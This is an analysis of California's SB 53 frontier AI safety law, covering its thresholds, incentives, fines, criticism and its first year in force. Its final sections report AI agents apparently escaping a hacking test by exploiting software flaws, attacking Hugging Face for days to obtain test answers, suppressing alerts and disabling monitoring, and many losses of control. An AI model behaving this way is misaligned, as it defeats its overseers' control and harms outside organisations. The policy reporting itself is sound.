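SB 53 would cover **a well-funded start-up** in part. Suppose a company raises $2 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and has sales of $50 million. The company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment isn't revenue, unless a richer company controls it. It must publish the basic report, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It doesn't need a safety framework or an anonymous channel, and it doesn't have to publish the results of any risk assessments or send summaries about internal use to the state.

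Even the duties the start-up does have are hard to enforce. The clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not use it against the start-up for failing to report an incident. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. If the start-up's sales passed $500 million in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer at the start of 2027.

Industry groups criticized this gap while the bill was before the legislature. They cited the expert report, which had warned against thresholds based on developer size and used DeepSeek as its example of a small company with an influential model. They proposed basing coverage on the model's risk instead, which would have widened the law in one respect. The legislature preferred to spare smaller companies, and wrote in its findings that it might need further legislation for them. The California Department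 of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered, which they currently can't do even for Meta.

### Which laggards the law reaches

SB 53 applies to companies based on size, so it covers those that lag on safety only if they also train very large models. xAI is the best example. It published its finished framework late and released a major model without a safety report, and the law now requires it to publish both. Meta is probably covered too, but SB 53 doesn't address its refusal to sign the EU Code, which made it known for lagging on safety. Meta can also comply fully with SB 53 without using independent evaluators.

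Most of the companies that did least about their Seoul promises fall outside SB 53. Six of the original signatories had published no framework for severe risks by December 2025. Three of them appear on Epoch AI's list of large models from around mid-2025, with top estimates of 1.0 × 10^25 operations for Inflection AI, 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral AI and 3.6 × 10^25 for Zhipu.ai. The other three, IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, aren't on the list. Some of the six may have trained larger models since. If none has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, SB 53 requires nothing from any of them, even though IBM and Samsung have revenues far above $500 million.

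## Why require by law what most companies already do?

Supporters presented SB 53 largely as a way to turn existing practice into law. In September 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, the office of its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, issued a press release titled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

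The argument for making common practice mandatory combines three claims: that a law makes the remaining companies do what most already do, stops the others from backsliding, and lets the state enforce what companies have published. Each claim could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### Laggards, leaders and broken promises

Tran (2025) makes the claim about laggards most directly in *Governing Frontier AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. She writes that SB 53 formalises what a few developers such as Anthropic already did, and compels openness from those that had not followed best practice. Her example is xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content. The example fits only partly, because antisemitic posts fall far short of the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The missing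 safety report for Grok 4 is a better example. The claim holds only for laggards that train very large models.

Anthropic (2025) was more worried about the leaders. When it endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, it warned that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, the law is useful even when every company already discloses, because it makes stopping harder.

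Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause, less than six months later, is decent evidence that the pressure exists. But the pledge concerned what Anthropic would do, not what it would publish, and SB 53 doesn't require any company to pause. Holden Karnofsky also notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the pledge had always been open to revision if other developers didn't keep similar ones. How firmly a company holds to such a promise depends on what it expects its competitors to do, so a law that bound them too would make the promise firmer.

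Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can monitor and enforce. Enforcement depends on somebody noticing a breach, however, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but if a company quietly skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the state might not find out for years, if ever.

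### Why two companies might both stop disclosing

Anthropic's warning is about incentives, and a simple game shows how they could work. Two companies, A and B, compete with similar models, and each decides whether to publish its safety results or withhold them. Withholding saves time, hides awkward results and keeps useful information from the competitor. The numbers are invented and stand for each company's profit, with A's first.

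| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A withholds** | 12, 7 | 9, 9 |

If B discloses, A gets 10 by disclosing and 12 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 7 by disclosing and 9 by withholding. So A gets 2 more by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both withhold and get 9 each, although each would get 10 if both disclosed.

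Now suppose a company that withholds can expect to pay a penalty of 3. If its competitor discloses, the company gets 12 − 3 = 9 by withholding and 10 by disclosing. If its competitor withholds, it gets 9 − 3 = 6 by withholding and 7 by disclosing. Disclosing is therefore better whatever the competitor does, and the same is true for any expected penalty above 2. Both companies disclose, neither pays the penalty, and each ends up with 1 more than it would have had without the law. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that binds itself.

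This result depends on the numbers. If each company got 11 instead of 9 when both withheld, they would be better off both withholding, and both would oppose the law. The law might still be worth having, because the table leaves out everyone else who benefits from knowing what the models can do. Supporters who talk only about a level playing field make the case sound mainly about fairness between companies, when the public has the larger stake.

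The law also has to apply to both companies. Suppose it doesn't apply to B, which keeps withholding, as DeepSeek could under SB 53. A discloses to avoid the penalty and gets 7. Without the law, A would also have withheld and got 9. A law that binds only some competitors can thus leave the companies it covers worse off than no law at all. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, raised a similar worry in a letter to legislators, warning that SB 53 could stifle frontier development in California while it continued elsewhere.

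### Is a million dollars enough?

A fine works as it does in the game only if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by withholding. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's new model would bring in $10 million a day, but the developer needs two more weeks to finish its risk assessments and write the report. Waiting would cost it $140 million in sales. Releasing the model on time without the report would cost at most $1 million if a court counted one violation. Waiting would be cheaper only if the Attorney General were certain to win on more than 140 separate violations. Some customers would buy two weeks later, but even if the company eventually recovered 95% of the sales, the delay would cost it $7 million.

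The maximum fine is small even for the smallest companies that count as large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so less than 18 hours of revenue would cover the maximum fine.

A $1 million fine might still be enough where a company gains little by withholding information. If a developer has already run its tests, publishing a summary may take a few days of staff time, and the fine is plausibly larger than that cost unless the results are embarrassing. So the fine may deter companies from neglecting paperwork, but it would hardly deter one that wanted to skip weeks of testing to beat a competitor.

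The fine would not deter that company, but the risk to its reputation might. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists a loss of goodwill among AI users as a risk alongside the penalty. Investors and journalists would also learn from a state lawsuit that a company may have broken a safety law, which is harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint about a broken pledge.

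SB 53 leaves all existing legal duties and remedies in place, according to AGORA's copy of the text. Wiener's office stressed that the Act creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, but an injured person could still sue for negligence, and evidence that the developer had ignored its own framework might help show that it was careless. A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case can recover reasonable lawyers' fees, so more employees may be able to afford to sue. Several of the same companies also face much larger fines in the EU for related failures.

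Large companies probably also follow clear legal duties more readily than this arithmetic suggests. A chief executive can drop a voluntary promise as a business decision, but breaking the law usually means overruling the company's lawyers and perhaps explaining the decision to the board.

### What if customers already reward disclosure?

Customers might make a company disclose even if no law does. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal requirements when companies buy AI services, raise money or acquire other firms. Losing a few large contracts over a missing report could cost a developer far more than $1 million.

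Suppose customers pay a premium worth 3 to any company that discloses. If the competitor discloses, disclosing earns 13 in the game and withholding earns 12. If the competitor withholds, disclosing earns 10 and withholding earns 9. So both companies disclose with or without the law. If the premium is only 1, withholding still earns more, but by 1 instead of 2, so an expected penalty just above 1 is enough to make both companies disclose. A fine that is too small on its own can therefore be enough when customers provide part of the incentive.

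The premium may be small for catastrophic risk in particular. Someone who buys a coding assistant bears almost none of the harm if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, so they have little reason to pay extra for evidence that it won't. Buyers have much more reason to ask about reliability or the security of their own data, but SB 53 doesn't require reports on either as such.

Customers and the press may also punish a company for withholding only when its competitor discloses. Suppose the damage to its reputation then lowers its payoff by 3. Each company does best by doing what the other does. If its competitor discloses, a company gets 10 by disclosing and 12 − 3 = 9 by withholding. If its competitor withholds, it gets 7 by disclosing and 9 by withholding.

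This version probably comes closest to what happened among the large American developers. Nearly all of them published frameworks before any American law required it, and xAI's failure to report on Grok 4 stood out. Such a norm can last for years, but it could also break down quickly if one big developer stopped publishing, suffered little for it, and others followed. A law could help even if the state never had to sue anyone, because each company would have more reason to expect the others to keep disclosing.

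### Is the law redundant?

The simplest objection to SB 53 is that it requires companies to do what they already do. The law's supporters mostly accept this description. Brookings writes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow", and so levels the playing field "rather than creating entirely new duties". If a company actually follows these practices, the law changes little at first, but it could keep the company from dropping them later.

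Existing practice also makes a law easier to justify because it shows that companies can carry out the duties. According to Williams and Freund, voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A dozen companies had already written such frameworks and stayed in business, so legislators knew it was possible.

The objection is also hard to reconcile with another complaint from the same side. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, lobbied against the bill and warned that it would require duplicative reporting and stifle innovation. Requiring a system card that a company already publishes can't add a heavy burden, so if the law is burdensome, the burden must come mainly from requirements that companies weren't already meeting.

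The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use unnecessary, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047, raises the concern that companies will have to file these summaries even when nothing has changed, and that routine filings could bury the warnings that matter. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing a different schedule, but Reason is right that the summaries are of little use unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them.

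The business groups also complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. This is true, but the Act allows a developer to file an amended report once it learns more.

### Does it protect the biggest companies?

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, said the law risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He acknowledged that it contained some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but objected that it regulates how companies develop the technology.

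*The Precautionary Empire*, by the firm a16z, describes AI regulation as a case of "baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from the American campaigns against alcohol, in which Baptists supported bans on moral grounds while bootleggers profited from them. On this account, idealists campaign for AI safety rules to protect the public, and opportunists join them to protect their market share.

This can happen, but SB 53 is a poor example because its thresholds leave start-ups with light duties or none. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill with a lower revenue threshold, notes that even that version did not affect small open-source developers who would struggle to afford compliance. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill spared too many small developers.

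Compliance is also unlikely to cost enough to keep a competitor out. SB 1047, which used the same computing threshold as SB 53, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which suggests how large these companies' budgets are. Suppose that complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year, which is a guess and probably a high one. That is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.0025% for Meta. The cost weighs more on the smaller company, but 1% of revenue seems unlikely to decide which of them survives.

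SB 53 may also have indirect effects. Brookings says some critics fear that companies will keep a model just below the computing threshold, or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. It also reports that some investors expect customers to demand similar documents from companies the law doesn't cover. Producing those documents would be a real cost, though customers could have demanded them without SB 53.

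According to Tran, Anthropic was the only major developer that openly supported the law. If the law favored the biggest developers, we would expect more of them to have asked for it. In 2024, when investors described SB 1047 as a ploy by the market leaders to shut out competitors, no Big Tech company had publicly supported that bill, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

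Accounts of what the other developers did in 2025 conflict. Tran reports that OpenAI and Google lobbied against SB 53, while Brookings writes that they had not opposed it. Trade groups may explain some of the difference. For example, the Business Software Alliance, whose members included OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, wrote to oppose the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI welcomed its path towards harmonisation with federal rules, Lima-Strong reports. The companies seem to have preferred no state law but found this one tolerable. Even Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 as more balanced, according to Tran.

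Anthropic had an obvious interest in the law. It already published a framework and detailed system cards, so SB 53 would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that published neither. In the first version of the game, a company that discloses while its competitor withholds earns a profit of 7, and the competitor earns 12. If a penalty is large enough to make the competitor disclose too, each company earns 10.

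Anthropic's endorsement is weak evidence that SB 53 is good policy, because the company had a commercial reason to support it. But that interest doesn't count against the level-playing-field argument. If the argument is right, a company that already meets the rules will want them made law. Outsiders could have learned more about Anthropic's motives if it had supported rules it did not yet meet. Anthropic did ask in its endorsement for later rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards, but it already published a good deal of that detail.

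The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. That is a fair question about any company that wins trust by advertising its caution, and it is also a reason to want such promises in law. Andreessen Horowitz invests in the kind of company it says the law would force out of the market. Since both sides have money at stake, their arguments should be judged on their merits.

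### Will companies make vaguer promises?

SB 53 may discourage the clear promises that it needs in order to be enforceable. A company could write in its framework, "We will not release a model that lies more than half the time on this test." Or it could write, "We may consider further safeguards if results on honesty concern us." The company's lawyers will presumably recommend the second, because breaking the first promise now risks a lawsuit, while nobody could prove that the company had broken the second.

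The law gives companies plenty of room to do this, because they set their own standards. An earlier version of the bill was stricter about content. According to the Business Software Alliance, it would have required developers to describe their testing procedures and say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments.

The trade group had warned that such detail could give bad actors "a roadmap". That is a legitimate reason to leave some things out, but not to be vague about everything. A company can state which test result would stop a release without explaining how to get around its safeguards.

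One reply to the objection is that the frameworks were already vague, which limits how much clarity they could lose. The Act also prevents a company from omitting a subject entirely or deleting a firm promise without announcing it.

Another reply is that the penalty is too small to make any company rewrite its policy. This is awkward for the law's supporters, who expect bad publicity from a lawsuit to deter companies where the fine doesn't. The same publicity would make a clear promise riskier to write down, so the more the law deters companies from breaking their frameworks, the more reason they have to promise less in them.

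Anthropic avoided the problem by keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, which the state can't enforce in the same way. The objection therefore seems largely right about new promises. It is weaker as an argument against having a law, because without one the state couldn't enforce the clear promises either. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring certain specifics, such as a stated limit on a named test, but they would have to give up some of the flexibility that made SB 53 acceptable to the industry.

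### Would fifty states make fifty laws?

Opponents also argued that a state was the wrong body to make these rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, warned of "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 AI-related laws in 38 states over the previous twelve months. Most concerned consumer protection and bias, and none focused on catastrophic risk as SB 53 did, so a patchwork of laws on that subject was still mostly a prediction.

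The prediction was reasonable, because the bills in other states used different definitions. Reason Foundation compares two of them. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in late 2025, used training costs as well as computing power as criteria and could reach some models that cost as little as $5 million to build. A Michigan bill did not use computing power as a criterion and covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A developer might have had to work out separately for each state whether the law applied to it.

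Differences in the duties themselves are often easier to handle. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, gave a company 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A company covered by both laws could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, though having to send two reports would be a nuisance. It would be much worse if one state forbade what another required, but laws that only require disclosure seldom conflict in that way.

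Two members of Andreessen Horowitz's legal and policy staff make the constitutional version of the argument. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They rely on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that burden commerce in other states too heavily. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) add that judges are supposed to weigh the costs of such a law against its benefits but almost never have the data to do it well. If data are that scarce, it is also difficult to establish their claim that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for start-ups to compete.

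SB 53 contains some protection against fragmentation. It prevents Californian cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and a company that follows the federal standard doesn't have to satisfy California's separately. Tran calls this "cooperative AI federalism", but the provision covers only incident reporting and has no effect until a suitable federal standard exists. Other states could help by copying SB 53's definitions, and both Reason and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggest that the law could serve as a model.

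The level-playing-field argument favours a national or international law, because a wider law would cover more of the companies that compete with each other. Anthropic said in its endorsement that it would prefer federal rules. It disagreed with the opponents about what to do in the meantime, arguing that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. Earlier in 2025, Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but lawmakers voted it out. The moratorium would have spared developers a patchwork of state laws, but with no comprehensive federal law on AI, it would also have left them free to stop publishing their safety frameworks.

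## What changed once SB 53 was in force?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI published new or fuller safety frameworks in the months around 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. By late November, California had announced no enforcement action under the law. It sued OpenAI that month over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, but the title of its complaint cited two older laws.

### One policy or two?

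A large developer can meet SB 53's main duty by writing a new document for the law or by updating its existing safety policy to comply. Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and announced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) thirteen days before the Act took effect. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. These risks closely match the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework also sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

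The Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary, so Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic can also change its compliance framework, but California can sue if the company doesn't follow the version in force.

The split between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework affects how the company can change its commitments on protecting model weights, which both documents cover. In February 2026 Anthropic turned its promise to protect weights against theft by nation-states into a recommendation. Because the promise was in the voluntary policy, the company did not have to explain the change to California. If the promise had been in the compliance framework, the Act would still have allowed the change, but Anthropic would have had to keep it until it revised the framework, and then publish its reasons.

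Anthropic argued that the law stops companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments once models become more capable or competition grows. That is accurate for a compliance framework, as long as "quietly" is read literally, since a company could still abandon its commitments openly.

Meta instead put its SB 53 duties into its general safety policy, which it updated in April 2026. A single document is easier for outsiders to follow, but any ambitious statement in it may become legally binding, which gives the company a reason to leave such statements out.

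### The AI Safety Index before and after

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) roughly compares the companies before and after SB 53 took effect. The Institute grades AI companies about twice a year. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (mainly how a company plans to keep very advanced AI under control), governance, and information sharing. The Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, such as model cards, and from a survey of the companies.

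Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area. The Institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0. The previous edition came out in December 2025, a month before the Act took effect.

| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
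| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |

The average of the five fell slightly, from 1.87 to 1.78. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The two editions can be compared, with some care. The Institute kept 35 indicators from December and added two, on how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use of their models. The experts choose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a small change in a score reflects a change at the company or a difference in grading.

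Some of these changes are very small. If seven experts each grade six areas, and every grade counts equally, a company's score is the average of 42 grades. When one expert lowers one grade by a single step, such as from B to B−, the score falls by about 0.3 ÷ 42, or 0.007. Anthropic's decline of 0.01 is therefore equivalent to one expert lowering one or two grades by a single step. OpenAI's decline of 0.03 is hardly more meaningful, although its letter grade fell from C+ to C because its score crossed the 2.3 cutoff.

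xAI's fall is much too large to dismiss in this way. The new indicators don't explain it either, because both belong to the area of current harms, which makes up a sixth of the score. That area alone would have had to fall by about 3.1 points, from slightly above a B to an F, to lower the total by 0.52.

The index also measures more than safety practice. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary commitments, including the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Meta's refusal of the Code therefore lowers its score directly, even though the refusal is weak evidence of how Meta tests its models. xAI did not answer the survey, so its low score may partly reflect how little it tells outsiders. But Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, had the lowest score of the nine companies, 0.33.

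### Fuller frameworks with "weak teeth"

The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of all five American companies had become more complete but still "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

Meta's framework, for example, gave more detail on how the company identifies risks, but the Institute still asked for measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. Google DeepMind's framework had expanded to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company, but it remained unclear which body at Google could stop a release unless executives agreed. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The Institute criticised xAI most sharply, because it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing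 the model.

None of these criticisms means that a company has broken SB 53. Under the Act, a company can describe its thresholds in words, leave the final decision to its chief executive and hire no outside auditor, as long as it is honest about this in its framework. So the frameworks could become longer and more complete without limiting the companies much more than before.

The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. SB 53 does not require companies to pledge to pause.

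### Did the law change the scores?

If SB 53 mostly codifies what leading companies already do, it should barely change their scores and should raise the scores of companies that lag behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this prediction, and so does Meta, whose revised framework borrows a phrase from the Act. xAI does not fit, because its score fell by almost half even though SB 53 covers it more clearly than the other four companies.

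Even Meta's gain might have causes other than SB 53. The Commission was about to start enforcing the AI Act, and the Institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in both the United States and the EU. Meta also updated its framework on the same day in April 2026 that it released a major new model, so it may well have revised the document as much for the model as for either law.

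A better test would compare the companies with similar ones that the law doesn't cover. The closest candidates in the index are Chinese. Between the two editions, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) fell from D to D−, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D−. Meta did better than all of these and xAI did worse than at least one, so there is no pattern. The Chinese companies are also a poor control group because they operate under different rules at home.

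The scores also can't show whether the law stopped companies from disclosing less under competitive pressure, which was part of why supporters wanted it. If it did, scores would have stayed the same, and nobody knows what Anthropic's or OpenAI's score would have been without the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the Act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for sorting models by risk. A model in this category might help someone cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

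The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the companies' Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of not following this framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. Since SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, the omission would have been illegal.

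OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify the intention.

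The dispute therefore depends first on what OpenAI had promised. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria unclear to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The timing looks bad for OpenAI. It explained its rule in the report on the very model that would otherwise break it, so it will struggle to convince people that it always meant the rule that way. But that doesn't prove its reading is wrong, and a framework written before SB 53 may not have had a lawyer's precision.

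Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it would still have to be right that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI wanted to release the model and judged this itself, relying on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But it has said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The evidence Nolan reports isn't enough to settle whether OpenAI was right about the model.

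OpenAI could have avoided most of this by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing a short justification within 30 days, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. He is right that compliance would have been easy, so a finding against OpenAI would be better evidence of how carefully the company handles its documents than of how dangerous the model was.

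The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By late November 2026, California had announced no penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have investigated and found no breach, or decided that it could not win. A court would have had to interpret a sentence that OpenAI itself wrote and later called ambiguous, which illustrates the concern that companies benefit from making vague promises under such laws. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and no court has yet interpreted one under SB 53.

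The Act did at least change the kind of answer a company had to give. When xAI exceeded its own limit on dishonesty in 2025, it only had to say that the limit didn't apply to coding models. OpenAI made a similar argument, but under the Act it also had to defend a legal position.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a reportable incident?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was far more serious, but SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

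Nobody was hurt and the damage was not on the scale of a catastrophe, so three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI, a research group on AI law, thought the attack might meet one or more of these conditions, but doubted that it qualified. Each condition leaves room for argument. The agents got out by exploiting a flaw in the software around them, which bypasses a control without obviously deceiving anyone. They were taking a hacking test at the time, so a lawyer for OpenAI could say that the test was designed to elicit hacking. A lawyer for the state could answer that OpenAI, as KQED noted, had not told the agents to break out.

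The hardest point to settle may be whether the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for two and a half days before OpenAI knew of it, which suggests it did. But the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to a test, which is far from causing the $1 billion in damage that the Act sets as its threshold.

A later discovery at OpenAI fits the definition better. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that suppresses an alert is acting against its developer's monitoring, and arguably deceiving the people who rely on it. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also filed a report with the state, and the state's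 annual summaries will not name companies.

The 15-day reporting deadline also has a weakness, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

If the Act covered losses of control that cause no injury, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing the stricter SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

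OpenAI also came to favour a stricter law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state in August to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. They would watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which is roughly what had happened to Hugging Face. The amendment would address incidents that a company fails to notice, but the wording Engadget quotes doesn't mention a duty to report them.

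### The states turn to older laws

Other states acted before California did. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in 14 other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman. They said OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, and mentioned consumer protection and data privacy but named no statute.

They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including any about earlier break-ins and employees' concerns over safeguards. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop running tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. SB 53 does not require such a halt, even in California, and no court order backed the letter, so OpenAI was free to refuse.

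At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), added that the department was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

On 16 November the California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and its affiliated company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it used secure test environments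 and robust monitoring. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state alleges that the company responded to the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accused the company of withholding details of the full range of incidents it knew about.

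No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson has a point, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But if the state can prove that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances about the problem, it could reply that OpenAI isn't excused just because its competitors have the same problem.

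The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the state's Civil Code on public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers the community at large, and a court can order whoever causes it to stop. The lawsuit takes the old idea that a business may not run experiments that leave everyone else to pay for protection against them, and applies it to a new danger.

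These laws suit the case better than SB 53 in several ways. They don't require that anybody died or that a model used a certain amount of computing. According to the Associated Press, the state has asked the judge to impose civil penalties and to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones the state calls risky. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But the older laws are general, so Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's way of testing was unfair or a nuisance, whereas under SB 53 he would only have to show that the company had departed from its published framework.

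SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state pursue unlawful practices, including breaches of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, the same facts might show a breach of SB 53, even without a reportable incident, because the duty to follow the framework is separate from the duty to report.

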